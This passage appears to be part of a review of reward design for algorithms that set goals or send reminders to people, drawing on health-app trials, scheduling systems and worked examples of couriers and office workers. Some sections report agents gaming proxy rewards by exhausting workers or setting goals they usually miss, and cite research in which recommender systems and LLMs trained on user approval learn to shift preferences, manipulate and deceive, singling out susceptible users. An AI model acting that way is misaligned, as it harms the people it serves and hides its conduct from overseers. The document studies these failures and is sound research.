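Sometimes a phone cannot measure the outcome that matters. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in LowSalt4Life 2, a trial for people with high blood pressure. When a participant arrives at a grocery store or restaurant, an algorithm decides whether to send a reminder from an app that helps people find low-salt food. The researchers wanted to know whether the person then chose less salty food. Asking each time would have burdened participants, many would not have answered, and the answers might have been wrong. Laboratory tests cannot link salt intake to a single visit. So the algorithm's reward is 1 if the person uses the app within 30 minutes of arriving and 0 otherwise.

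Gonzalez and colleagues chose 30 minutes because it was long enough to catch people who look something up while shopping and short enough to exclude unrelated use. Even this quick signal is scarce, since they expected two to four visits a week. The algorithm therefore waits two months before its first update, also because each update takes a lot of computation.

Gonzalez and colleagues also explain when the proxy fails. Early in the trial, people do not yet choose low-salt food routinely, so using the app is a reasonable sign that they are thinking about it. By the final month, a participant for whom the programme has worked may choose well without the app. The reward then counts this success as a failure, and the algorithm may send fewer reminders than the team would like. The team accepted this because people tire of reminders anyway, and they plan to examine after the trial whether the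 proxy was suitable.

The error is mild in that trial, since the people it affects are doing well and get left alone. It could be worse at work, where a courier who is afraid of missing her target may open the app every ten minutes to check her progress. An agent rewarded for engagement would learn to set more targets like that one.

### Charging the agent for delayed harm

Oralytics, an app that encourages people to brush their teeth, instead keeps a quick reward but subtracts a penalty when an action is likely to do harm later. Twice a day, an algorithm decides whether to send the user a message. Messages may help in the moment, but people who get too many start to ignore them. The designers did not expect to have enough data to train an algorithm that plans ahead, so they used a contextual bandit and added the penalty because a bandit does not otherwise account for delayed harm.

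Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, solved this with a surrogate reward, one deliberately altered so that the learner serves the true aim better:

R = Q − C

Q is the quality of the brushing session that follows, measured by a sensor in the toothbrush. It equals the seconds spent brushing minus the seconds spent pressing too hard, up to a maximum of 180, so that the algorithm has no reason to encourage excessive brushing. C is zero if the algorithm sends no message. If it sends one,

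C = ξ₁ × 1[B̄ > 111] × 1[Ā > 0.5] + ξ₂ × 1[Ā > 0.8]

where each bracket is again 1 if true and 0 if not. B̄ is the user's average brushing quality over the past week, and Ā is the share of the past week's 14 decision times at which the algorithm sent a message, both with more weight on recent sessions. The first part applies to people who already brush well and have had messages more than about half the time. The second applies to anyone who has had them more than about 80% of the time. The designers set both ξ₁ and ξ₂ to 100.

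For a user who has averaged 120 seconds and received messages 60% of the time, sending another message deducts 100 from the reward, so it raises the reward only if it adds more than 100 seconds to the next session. At 90%, the deduction is 200, which is more than the maximum score for a session, so it works almost like a ban on further messages until that percentage falls.

Trella and colleagues tested different values of ξ₁ and ξ₂ on simulated users. Brushing was worst without a penalty in every setting, both on average and for the user at the 25th percentile. The best values varied, and higher penalties worked better when simulated users tired of messages more severely. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the simulation used brushing records from 13 people who had never received a message, so the researchers had to assume how people would respond. They also assumed that users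 become less responsive under exactly the conditions that trigger the penalty, which made the penalty very likely to help.

*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a later trial of the app, whose algorithm used a reward of this kind. The trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 and enrolled 79 dental patients in Los Angeles for 70 days each, with usable data from 72. Everyone had the same algorithm, so the trial shows that the method can run in practice but not whether people would have brushed worse without the cost term.

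HeartSteps, an app for people with raised blood pressure, handles the same problem with a running count of recent prompts. In *Personalized HeartSteps*, Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019) reward the algorithm for the number of steps, on a logarithmic scale, that the user takes in the 30 minutes after each of five daily decisions. The count, called the "dosage", shrinks by 5% at each decision and rises by one if the user has received a suggestion since the previous decision. A single suggestion still has half its weight after nearly three days. The algorithm is less likely to send another suggestion when the expected gain in steps is small compared with the estimated later harm at the current dosage. It updates that estimate every night, whereas experts set the Oralytics thresholds, which stay fixed.

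Either method could work for targets. A designer might subtract a penalty from the agent's reward whenever it sets a demanding target for a courier who has already had one on most days that week. However, the penalty in Oralytics exists to improve later brushing, and the designers judged it by total brushing quality, which is close to the patient's own interest. An employer who copied the method with deliveries in place of brushing would set the penalty at whatever level produced the most deliveries over the season, even if another level suited the courier better.

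### Outcomes that take weeks or months

Instead of correcting a quick measure, a designer can reward the slow outcome itself. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, did this for learning. Participants had to choose the better of two exercise plans for fictional people, with an AI system that was sometimes wrong. For each question, an algorithm chose whether to show no help, an explanation, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button to request help. Its reward was

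r = (1 − w)p + wd

where p is 1 if the person answers the current question correctly, d is 1 if they later answer a test question on the same concept without help, and w sets the balance.

The value of d is unknown when the algorithm chooses the type of help. Offline reinforcement learning avoids this problem by learning from a completed set of records instead of live interaction. Buçinca and colleagues first collected answers from 142 people who had received help largely at random. Because the data already included the test results, they could credit each piece of help with what the person had learned by the end. Offline learning also avoids having the agent experiment on people as it learns, although collecting the records still required giving people random help.

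They then tested the resulting policies on 316 people and again on 964. Both times, people under the policy trained for accuracy made better decisions than people who always saw a recommendation with an explanation. People under the policy trained for learning learned more than those under the accuracy policy only in the first experiment, and only if they scored low on a questionnaire about enjoying mental effort. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the learning signal was weak and that none of the four types of help reliably teaches people much. The second reason also applies to goal setting, because adding fatigue to the reward will not make a courier less tired if every target the agent can choose leaves her equally tired.

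Health outcomes take even longer to appear. *Precision Physical Activity Prescription via Reinforcement Learning for Functional Actions* (Lin, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used step counts and medical records from 205 people to learn how much each person should walk over the next 90 days. The reward falls as a risk score based on weight, blood sugar and blood pressure rises. It also falls with the square of average daily steps, to discourage extreme advice. That penalty is 0.2 at 10,000 steps and 0.8 at 20,000, while the largest contribution from any single health measure is 0.42. The learned advice centres on about 10,000 steps a day, presumably in part because of the size of the penalty. The study learned the policy entirely from past records and did not test it on anyone.

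A reward based on medical data can still have the problems of a proxy. The risk score comes from a statistical model of mortality, in which a body mass index (BMI, weight adjusted for height) of 21 adds 0.42 to the risk and one of 27 adds nothing. By this score, the agent does better if a slim person gains weight. Such patterns can arise because serious illness makes people thin, but the agent cannot detect that low weight may be a result of illness rather than a cause of death.

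### Mixing in welfare terms

An operator could instead keep its own measure and add terms for the worker, each with a weight. The weights then decide how much protection the terms provide. *NurseSchedRL* (2025), a system for assigning nurses to patients, uses

R = 2 + 5 × skill match − 0.0005 × distance − 0.2 × min(fatigue/60, 1) + continuity bonus

According to the paper, the fatigue term accounts for the well-being of the workforce. The deduction stops growing at a fatigue score of 60 and never exceeds 0.2, while skill match has a weight of 5. An improvement of 0.04 in skill match is therefore enough to offset sending an exhausted nurse instead of a fresh one. Every assignment also earns a fixed 2 points to encourage active scheduling. This is ten times the largest fatigue deduction, so fatigue alone will never lead the agent to let a nurse rest.

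A welfare term can also be a proxy that suits the employer. *Optimising task allocation to balance business goals and worker well-being* (2025) concerns financial-services staff who check possible errors. It assumes that false alarms are tedious and finding real errors is rewarding, so it scores a set of tasks by the average probability that each alert is genuine. The assumption may well be true of many people, but the firm would want to maximise roughly the same score anyway. A checker with too many genuine errors to fix in a day would also score highly, though the paper treats overwork separately, through the likelihood of finishing on time.

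The most careful attempt to measure several aspects of work is a planning system for a car-parts factory. In *Optimizing Fairness in Production Planning*, Nasuta, Cisi and colleagues (2025) describe an algorithm that assigns workers to production lines and is rewarded according to three scores between 0 and 1. The scores are preference, taken from questionnaires; experience, based on training and proficiency; and "resilience", which is measured with wearable sensors and is higher when the work causes less strain. When the schedule is complete, the algorithm also receives a fairness score of 1 − 4σ², where σ² is the variance across workers in their average preference for their assignments.

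The choice of weights traded preference against resilience. When the reinforcement learning version gave weight to preference and fairness, the average preference score was 0.60 and the resilience score 0.36. With the weight on resilience instead of preference, the scores were 0.48 and 0.47. Equal weights for all the factors gave 0.52 and 0.44. Somebody has to decide whether a less strenuous job is worth more than a preferred one, and workers may disagree. The fairness score can also fall when both workers are better off. If two workers both get assignments they rate at 0.2, it is a perfect 1. If one gets an assignment rated 0.6 and the other 1.0, it drops to 0.84, although both are far better off than at 0.2. The preference term corrects for this only if its weight is large enough.

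Ten experts gave the worker assignments an average of 8.47 out of 10 in simulated planning sessions. The workers did not rate the assignments, and nobody carried them out as part of the test.

### A worked example: two workers and one target

A small model makes it possible to compare several of these rewards with a welfare figure that real operators lack. Suppose a worker chooses how many tasks, q, to complete in a day so as to maximise

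βpq − (c/2)q² − λ × max(0, g − q)

The first term is pay, at p = 10 per task. The second is the burden of effort, which rises faster and faster as the day goes on, with c = 0.5. The third is the unpleasantness of falling short of the goal g, at λ = 4 for each task missed. β is the weight the worker gives to pay when deciding whether to carry on. Welfare is the same expression with β = 1, so pay counts in full.

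Worker A has a β of 1. Without a goal, she works until the effort of one more task, 0.5q, equals the 10 it pays, so she stops at 20 tasks. While she is short of a goal, each task also spares her 4 in disappointment, so a goal can get her to 28 tasks at most, where 0.5q = 14. Worker B has a β of 0.8. He works now but is paid next week, so he gives the pay too little weight and, without a goal, stops at 16 tasks, four fewer than would be best for him. A goal can get him to 24 at most.

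| Goal | A's output | A meets goal | A's welfare | B's output | B meets goal | B's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | – | 100 | 16 | – | 96 |
| 10 | 20 | Yes | 100 | 16 | Yes | 96 |
| 20 | 20 | Yes | 100 | 20 | Yes | 100 |
| 24 | 24 | Yes | 96 | 24 | Yes | 96 |
| 28 | 28 | Yes | 84 | 24 | No | 80 |
| 40 | 28 | No | 36 | 24 | No | 32 |

An agent rewarded for output gets 28 from worker A whether it sets a goal of 28 or 40. Because the reward is the same, chance or a quirk of the algorithm decides whether her welfare is 84, with the lower goal, or 36, with the higher one. The difference of 48 comes entirely from her disappointment at falling 12 tasks short, at 4 per task. Rewarding total earnings has the same problem, because she makes 280 with both goals. Earnings per hour are even less informative here, since they are identical for every goal in the table if every task takes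 the same time.

An agent rewarded for the number of goals met avoids the goal of 40, but it earns the same for goals of 10, 20 and 28. In practice, rain or illness can stop workers from meeting their goals, so the agent would drift towards the trivial goal of 10 because it is the safest. This goal doesn't harm A, but it doesn't help B, who stays at 16 tasks when a goal of 20 would have raised his welfare from 96 to 100. Weighting each goal met by its size removes the incentive to set trivial goals. Shu and Tian's simulated manager was rewarded in a similar way, earning the value of each completed goal. However, the agent then sets A a goal of 28 and B a goal of 24, the highest each can reach. This leaves A 16 worse off than with no goal, and B no better off.

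The reason not to reject goals altogether is that they can help Worker B. Any goal between 16 and 24 makes him better off, and 20 is ideal because it offsets his tendency to stop early. Cettolin and colleagues suggest that goals gave cassava workers similar help with self-control. But the best goal adds only 4 to Worker B's welfare, while a goal of 40 reduces it by 64.

The agent's reward could also be the operator's profit per task times output, plus the worker's welfare. With a profit of 1 per task, the agent sets both workers a goal of 22, which leaves each with a welfare of 99. With a profit of 2, both get a goal of 24 and B's gain disappears. With a profit of 4 or more, A's goal is back at 28. Any positive weight on welfare rules out the goal of 40, but how much lower the goal goes depends on how the operator values a unit of welfare against a unit of profit. Capping the goal directly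 avoids that comparison and belongs with the other limits on the algorithm.

These results depend on the model's assumptions. The workers know their costs exactly, every day is the same, and fatigue does not carry over. They cannot ignore the goal or quit, and meeting the goal brings them no pride. Each task they fall short by hurts as much as the last. With the diminishing sensitivity that Heath and colleagues described, each further missing task would hurt less, and A's output might fall at a goal of 40. An agent rewarded for output would then avoid 40, but it would choose the goal that produces the highest output, not the one that is best for A. Like Nofshin and colleagues' model, this one treats stopping early as a mistake, and B might disagree.

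That judgement is hard to check. A worker C might give pay its full weight but find the work more tiring and failure more unpleasant than B does, with β = 1, c = 0.625 and λ = 5. These values come from multiplying B's whole expression by 1.25, which does not change which output is best. Like B, C therefore completes 16 tasks without a goal, 20 with a goal of 20, and never more than 24. Yet C's welfare is 80 without a goal, 75 with a goal of 20 and 60 with a goal of 24, so C was right to stop at 16. An agent could not distinguish B from C using data on goals and output alone, however much it had. The operator would have to find out some other way, for instance by asking workers whether they wish they worked more than they do.

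## How the agent can raise its reward without helping the worker

An algorithm can recommend poor goals even when it asks people what they value. *A Cautionary Tale About AI-Generated Goal Suggestions* (Lieder, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes an assistant that asked users to put a value on each of their goals and recommended the one that scored best on a formula. Users rated the recommended goals as less useful than goals picked at random. Failures like this usually show up in the operator's data, but seldom in the measure used to reward the agent.

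### Goals that score well because they are short

The assistant calculated its advice from what each user typed in and did not learn from how people responded. It used a scoring method adapted from *Optimal to-do list gamification* (Stojcheski, Felso and Lieder, 2021), which gives each task on a to-do list a number of points to counter procrastination. Work is unpleasant now and its benefits come later, so people who consider only the immediate future put off important tasks. The points are meant to make the task that is best in the long run also the most attractive one now.

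The method treats the list as a Markov decision process in which actions take different amounts of time. The state records which tasks are finished. Each unit of time spent working has a small cost, and completing a goal earns the value the user gave it, minus a penalty for missed deadlines. The program then calculates V(s), the highest total reward the person can expect from state s onwards. Before some rescaling, the points for task a are

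f(s, a) = E[V(s′)] − V(s)

where s′ is the state after the task is finished and E denotes an average over how long the task might take. A task therefore earns points for improving the person's prospects. A list of 12 tasks has 4,096 possible states, but handling three goals of four tasks each separately reduces this to 56, which makes long lists manageable.

Stojcheski and colleagues assume that people always finish a task once they start it, and that tasks take about 39% longer than people estimate. They also give leisure a small, arbitrary value, leaving future work to determine how much people value their free time. Users of their app decide how many hours they want to work, which limits the harm a wrong value can do, but an employer that adopted the method might set the hours itself.

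Lieder and colleagues asked each user for the most important thing they wanted to do in their life and fixed its value at 100%. Users valued their other goals relative to it, divided them into milestones and estimated how many hours each milestone would take. The assistant ranked milestones by points per hour and recommended the goal with the highest-ranked milestone.

Starting with the goal that has the most value per hour is sensible if the estimates of value and time are both right. But ignoring the cost of effort, a novel worth 100 that needs 500 hours scores 0.2 per hour, while a photo album worth 10 that needs four hours scores 2.5. The scale ran from 1% to 100%, so users could not rate any goal at less than a hundredth of their life's ambition. Any goal that took under five hours, however trivial, would therefore score higher than the novel.

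The experiment recruited 259 participants online and randomly divided them into three groups. One group received the algorithm's recommendation, another used the same app but received a random goal, and the third named their most important goal for the coming week without the app. Participants rated the algorithm's goals as less useful, less interesting and less connected to their long-term aims than either random or self-chosen goals. The differences were modest. Whether the app chose the goal by algorithm or at random explained about 3% of the variation in usefulness ratings.

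On a ten-point scale, median motivation was 8 for self-chosen goals, 6.3 for the algorithm's goals and 6 for random ones. The algorithm's choices thus explain the low usefulness ratings, but motivation was lower for any suggested goal, good or bad. Lieder and colleagues attribute this to people's preference for goals they choose themselves.

People planned to spend a median of two hours in the next week on the algorithm's goal, compared with eight on a self-chosen goal. These figures are hard to compare because some goals may need only two hours of work. The app also asked for goals for the next month, whereas people without it named a goal for the week.

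Lieder and colleagues concluded that goals had scored well on points per hour mainly because they took little time to complete. Users probably understated how much more their biggest goals were worth and underestimated how long some small ones would take. The researchers inferred this from the ratings rather than testing it directly. They describe the algorithm's goals as easier to act on than random ones, but participants' ratings of how attainable the goals were did not differ reliably between the two groups.

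The researchers also considered whether the algorithm was right and people are poor judges of good goals. The results from the random group rule out the possibility that people simply favoured goals they had chosen themselves, since that would have given them no reason to rate random suggestions above the algorithm's. But people might still undervalue goals that score well per hour. Filing a tax return, for example, is dull and has little to do with anyone's life plan, but it may be the best use of an evening. To settle this, researchers would have to follow people long enough to see what they achieved and whether they were glad of it.

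A satisfaction survey would not have revealed the problem. On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated their satisfaction with the algorithm's suggestions at 0.61 on average, only slightly above the 0.57 for random suggestions. Without that comparison, 0.61 would look mildly encouraging. An employer could make the same comparison cheaply by sometimes picking a goal at random from the agent's menu. If an agent that earns a point per completed case chooses which files an office worker should finish today, it will tend to choose thin ones. The number of closed cases will rise while the average case gets shorter and the difficult files get older.

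### Goals the worker usually misses

In the two-worker example, an agent rewarded for output had no reason to prefer a goal of 28 to an unattainable goal of 40. Ordinary differences between days can even give the agent a reason to set goals that workers usually miss.

Suppose that, to avoid missing her goal, a worker will complete at most 24 tasks on a bad day, 28 on a normal day and 32 on a good day, and that the three kinds of day are equally common. With a goal of 28, she completes 24, 28 and 28, an average of 26.7, and misses the goal one day in three. With a goal of 32, she completes 24, 28 and 32, which raises her average to 28, but she misses the goal two days in three. The higher goal earns the agent more reward because she does more on good days, and her disappointment on the other days doesn't reduce that reward.

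This assumes that a distant goal never makes her give up. The model in *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* instead assumes that people pursue only targets within their reach. The best target is then the most distant one the person can reach, and any target beyond it achieves nothing. An agent setting targets for such people would learn from its own reward not to set them out of reach.

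The Rwandan advisers fell in between. They did not respond to reminders of extreme goals, but they usually missed even the goals that worked best. An agent trained on output data should therefore learn to avoid extreme goals, but not goals that disappoint people most of the time.

If the agent is doing this, the gap between goals and output grows, and workers meet fewer goals while doing about the same amount of work. Bad weather or illness can also lower the share of goals people meet, so the operator should compare workers who received different goals on the same days.

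### Output borrowed from tomorrow

An agent with a short horizon can get more deliveries today by exhausting the courier. In the earlier two-day example, her output fell the next day, but exhaustion often takes longer to reduce output.

Saig and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, modelled this delay for people who scroll through recommended content. They adapted equations that ecologists use for predators and prey:

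dv/dt = −av + b(1 − p)zv

dz/dt = cz(1 − z) − d(1 − p)zv

Here v is how often the person visits, z is their interest, between 0 and 1, and p is the share of visits on which the platform suggests a break instead of showing content. The other letters are positive constants. Interest leads to more visits, content uses up interest, and interest recovers on its own. Visits drop only some time after interest has run low, so a platform that tracks visits detects the problem late. Saig and Rosenfeld's algorithm learns when to suggest breaks. In tests on simulated users based on two real datasets, it produced more long-term engagement than short-sighted methods.

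An algorithm that looks further ahead may still not recommend rest, however. Let a/b be 0.25 and c/d be 1. Without breaks, the visit rate settles at 0.75 per unit of time, and every visit leads to content. If the platform suggests a break on half of the visits, interest doubles from 0.25 to 0.5 and the visit rate rises to 1, but only 0.5 visits per unit of time lead to content. Breaks therefore help a platform that counts visits but not one that counts items viewed, and no other schedule of breaks would raise the long-run average of items viewed. If couriers behaved in the same way, an agent rewarded for logins would learn to suggest rest, but an agent rewarded for deliveries would not, no matter how far ahead it planned.

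Even an agent that observes fatigue can cause burnout. *Sustainable Multi-Agent Crowdsourcing via Physics-Informed Bandits* (Banerjee, 2026) simulates a platform that assigns 200 jobs, one at a time, to a pool of 100 contractors. The algorithms choose who gets each job rather than setting targets. Each job tires the contractor who does it while the others recover. Once a contractor's fatigue passes a burnout threshold, their chance of success falls to a tenth of its normal level. Contractors close to the threshold signal that they want a lighter load.

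| Method | Jobs given to burnt-out contractors | Contractors used | Success rate, last 50 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best reputation first | 22.8 | 11.8 | 0.441 |
| Cheapest first | 6.2 | 13.8 | 0.463 |
| Standard bandit (LinUCB) | 0.2 | 99.6 | 0.518 |
| Banerjee's bandit | 25.8 | 7.6 | 0.555 |

Banerjee's bandit observes both fatigue and the contractors' signals, and it had the highest success rate. Yet it sent about as many jobs to burnt-out contractors as the reputation rule, which ignores fatigue, and 37% of its jobs went to people who had already asked for less work. Its reward is the success of the current job, and in this simulation fatigue doesn't affect success until the contractor crosses the burnout threshold, so until then the bandit has the same expected reward for choosing a tired expert as a rested one.

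The standard bandit avoided burnout by spreading the work across nearly everyone, which lowered success by less than four percentage points. Banerjee considers that impractical because a platform would have to keep re-engaging its whole pool. The cheapest-first rule also caused little burnout, because contractors' prices rose when they were in demand, which shifted work to others. The fatigue figures do not come from real people, so the simulation shows only that an algorithm can have fatigue data and still overwork people.

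An operator can detect delayed losses in output by varying targets at random and comparing output on the following days as well as on the day itself. For example, a hard target might add three deliveries today but remove four tomorrow, a net loss of one. This comparison will not detect harm that does not slow anyone down, such as a worsening knee.

### Learning only from those who stay

When workers quit, the agent stops receiving data about them. Suppose a platform has 100 couriers and raises its targets. The 60 strongest go from 19 deliveries a day to 20, while the other 40 are discouraged and drop from 14 to 10. Thirty of the 40 then quit. Average output was 17 deliveries a day before the change and is 18.6 among the couriers who remain, so the higher targets look like a success. If all 100 had stayed, the average would have been 16.

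Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data*, worked out when dropout biases estimates, made from old records, of how well a policy would perform. Standard estimates can remain unbiased if the recorded data fully explain who drops out, but they can be biased if dropout also depends on something unrecorded that is related to the outcome. In their sepsis example, patients who die have shorter records and were more seriously ill, so ignoring the deaths can distort estimates of how treatments affect severity.

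A common correction, inverse probability weighting, gives more weight to those who resemble the people who left. Only a quarter of the weaker couriers remain, so each of the ten counts four times:

(60 × 20 + 10 × 4 × 10)/100 = 16

This recovers the right answer because past deliveries show who the weaker couriers are and those who stayed are typical of those who left. It would fail if the couriers who quit had back pain that the platform had never recorded. Wang and colleagues stress that one cannot tell from the observed data alone which case applies, so someone has to judge from knowledge of the work, for instance after talking to people who have left.

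*Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (Wei, Qu and Miao, 2026) offers a partial remedy for cases where rewards are missing for reasons related to their size. The method uses what happens next as a clue to the missing value. If a courier skips a questionnaire about fatigue, her activity over the following days may help to indicate what she would have answered, but if she has resigned, there is no later activity to learn from.

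Skipped questionnaires are a realistic problem. *Harnessing Causality in Reinforcement Learning With Bagged Decision Times* (2024) describes a planned version of HeartSteps that can send up to five notifications a day for 36 weeks and takes its reward from surveys of how committed people feel to being active. The designers also expect people to disengage from the app if it notifies them too often. The people the notifications bother most may be the least likely to answer the surveys. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a review, warns that a missing response can be a sign of disengagement.

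The error can also grow over time. In the model of *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018), users whom a system serves badly are more likely to leave, and the system then retrains on those who stay. Even if the system starts out treating two groups equally, it can come to serve one of them worse and worse. On the courier platform, 60 of the 70 remaining couriers are strong, so the next round of learning would fit the targets even more closely to strong couriers.

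If average output rises among active couriers but not among everyone who was working on a given start date, the makeup of the workforce has changed more than its performance. Even a perfect statistical correction for this estimates only what people would have produced if they had stayed. It omits the harm of leaving, which may have been the main harm to a courier who needed the job.

### Changing what the worker wants

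An agent that depends on people's approval can earn it by satisfying their preferences or by changing those preferences. A courier might ask for targets that get her home by six. After months of targets that keep her out later, she may have dropped her evening class and sincerely rate those targets as fine. The agent would then earn reward for a change she might have refused at the start.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process to cover such cases by making the reward function depend on the person's state of mind, which the agent's actions can change. In one example, a recommender system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want them. The first gives the system a reward of −100 but turns Bob into a believer, so each later one gives it a reward of 100. Showing him nothing gives a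 reward of zero. Influencing Bob therefore lowers the system's total reward over one step, makes no difference over two, and raises it over three or more.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a simple class of problems. If an irreversible change in a person leads to a sufficiently higher average reward, an agent that plans far enough ahead will bring it about. The usual remedy for fatigue is a longer planning horizon, which lets the agent account for tomorrow's exhaustion but also gives it time to gain reward by changing people. A shorter horizon is not a reliable solution either, since a short-sighted system will still choose clickbait that gets attention now and erodes trust later.

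A worker's expectations can change even when his values don't. *Self-respecting worker in the precarious gig economy* (2019) models a worker who accepts a job only if it beats his reference level, a running average of his recent earnings minus the cost of his effort. A round without work counts as zero. If the old reference level makes up 80% of the new one, a worker who expects $10 will expect $8 after one idle round and $6.40 after two. An agent rewarded for low labour costs could therefore gain by making him wait. He would then willingly accept a lower offer, and a record of accepted offers would not show that the wait had lowered his expectations.

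Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of specifying which version of a person's preferences should count, and found problems with all of them. If the person's final judgement counts, the agent has an incentive to influence it. If the initial judgement counts, the agent may keep acting on wishes the person no longer has. For example, a courier who once wanted short hours may want longer ones after having a child. Using the preferences people would have developed without the system avoids some of these problems, but prevents the agent from helping people improve on those preferences.

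The strictest of the eight allows only policies that every possible version of the person would consider at least as good as having no system. Both the version of the courier who wants to be home by six and the version who no longer minds being late would have to approve. Often the only policy that passes is to do nothing. That is a serious drawback in education or therapy, where people come to change. It seems more acceptable at work, since few people take a job to have an app change what they want.

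Later work has mostly tried to limit influence rather than find the right judge. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes separate caps on how far a system may shift someone's preferences in total and in a single step. It says the right comparison depends on the setting, and suggests a human tutor as the standard for education. For a goal-setting agent, the standard might be a reasonable supervisor. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that personalised assistants usually target a user's current preferences, and so fail to account for changes in the user.

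Any such limit requires measuring the shift. Carroll and colleagues define influence as a difference from how the person's preferences would have developed if the system had taken no action. An operator could approximate this by periodically asking workers how many hours and what targets they would like, and comparing those who have the agent with a similar group who do not. In an earlier paper, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll and three co-authors proposed using a model of users to predict shifts before deployment and penalising unwanted ones. In simulations, systems trained with the penalty stayed closer to the shifts the researchers had defined as safe.

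All of this is theory and simulation, without data from workers. The nearest experimental evidence concerns language models, which could write the messages that accompany a goal. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained such models to earn approval from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. Comparing average preferences could easily miss a shift in so few people, so an operator would also need to look at the workers whose answers had changed most.

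## How workers adapt to the target

Workers adjust how they work once a number matters to them. They may neglect whatever the agent does not count, slow down to keep the next target low, or find ways to raise the count without doing more work. The agent then learns from records that its own targets have shaped.

### Effort moves to the task that counts

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked why so many employers pay a fixed wage even when they could measure output and pay for it. They argued that most jobs combine several tasks, and that paying for one draws workers' attention away from the others. Piece rates can lead workers to produce more at lower quality. If the employer inspects for quality, workers may neglect the machines instead. Critics of test-score bonuses for teachers similarly warned that teachers would drill the tested skills instead of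 encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

Suppose an office worker closes case files and also phones people who have misunderstood a decision. The agent's data include the files but not the calls. She chooses x files and y calls a day so as to maximise

(6 + b)x + 6y − ½x² − ½y² − ½xy

Each file and each call gives the worker 6 units of satisfaction, and the squared terms make each additional file or call more tiring than the one before. The last term represents how work on one task leaves her less energy for the other. The target adds b, the pressure to close one more file.

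| Pressure (b) | Files | Calls | Total value if a call is worth 1 file | Total value if a call is worth 3 files | Her satisfaction, leaving out b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 14 | 18 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 0 |

If an agent is rewarded for closed files, its reward triples from the top row to the bottom. The employer gains from the pressure if a call is worth less than two files and loses money if it is worth more, while the worker loses in both cases. The agent has no data on the value of the calls.

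Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that the case for rewarding one task weakens as the other tasks competing for a worker's attention become harder to measure. A fixed wage can then be best even if the employer can measure one task perfectly. They also suggested dividing work so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. Their model concerns pay, but the same reasoning applies to an unpaid target if missing it is unpleasant enough to change what people do.

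*The Effects of Quota Frequency on Sales Force Performance* (Chung and Narayandas, 2017) describes an experiment that found a shift of this kind at a Swedish electronics chain, which replaced monthly sales quotas with daily ones. Commission rates and the required sales per hour stayed the same. Weaker salespeople sold more, because a bad start to the month no longer put the quota out of reach. But staff sold more cheap items and fewer high-margin products, which hurt profits, and some of the best salespeople gave up partway through a bad day. Customers returned fewer goods, so the daily quotas do not seem to have led staff to push unwanted products. The comparison lasted only a month, and the control group had 26 salespeople in five shops. Still, an agent rewarded for revenue would have had no incentive to prefer higher-margin products.

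Workers who are given a goal for one task do not always neglect their other tasks. The goal can also increase effort on those tasks, if the tasks support each other or the goal makes people more motivated in general. In Rwanda, where reminders had modestly raised the targeted work of advisers who received them in time, Abel and colleagues checked whether the reminders also raised or lowered the advisers' other work. Inspectors gave the advisers' demonstration plots an average score of 0.79 without reminders, and reminders changed it by less than 0.01. Advisers without reminders got an average of 114 farmers to collect trees in a tree-planting campaign that had no goal. The results for those with reminders make a drop of more than about 3% unlikely.

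However, these checks include the many advisers whose reminders came too late, so the reminders produced little extra effort that could have come at the expense of other duties. The advisers were also volunteers who had chosen their own goals, and their supervisors had no way to penalise them for falling short. The result is reassuring about gentle reminders, but it is weak evidence about targets that people fear missing.

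### A company that counted AI queries

In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) could read what workers did to meet a target because each unit of output was a line of text. They studied a large Chinese medical-device company that in March 2025 gave about 5,000 office, sales and research staff an AI assistant that could search technical documents, customer records and regulations. Only 14.8% of employees tried it in the first month, so the company required everyone to send it at least 200 queries a month. Employees who missed the target once received a formal warning, and those who missed it repeatedly were fined 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay. Managers set the target, and no algorithm adjusted it.

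The requirement did get people to try the assistant. By the end of June, 59% of employees had used it at least once. But among employees who used it in a given month, 12% sent exactly 200 queries and 95% sent no more than 220. Activity was low in the first half of the month and more than doubled in the last few working days. Gong and colleagues classified 31% of queries as either personal and off-task or exact repeats of queries the same employee had sent earlier that month. The true share of padding is probably higher, because a repeat with even one word changed wasn't counted.

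After three months, branches reported that employees found 200 queries time-consuming and hard to reach. Headquarters lowered the target to 100 without looking at the query data. It announced the change in a memo that some branches took as binding and others as guidance. As a result, 19 branches switched in July, others followed later, and 15 still enforced the old target in December, so employees under the two targets could be compared in the same month.

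Lowering the target reduced usage by about 29 queries per employee per month, or 30%. Repeated and off-task queries accounted for 26 of the 29. Other queries fell by about 3, which could be chance, and the number scored as most relevant to the employee's job rose. People still aimed for the target, with 11% of active users sending exactly 100 queries, but a quarter exceeded it by more than 10%, up from 5% before the change.

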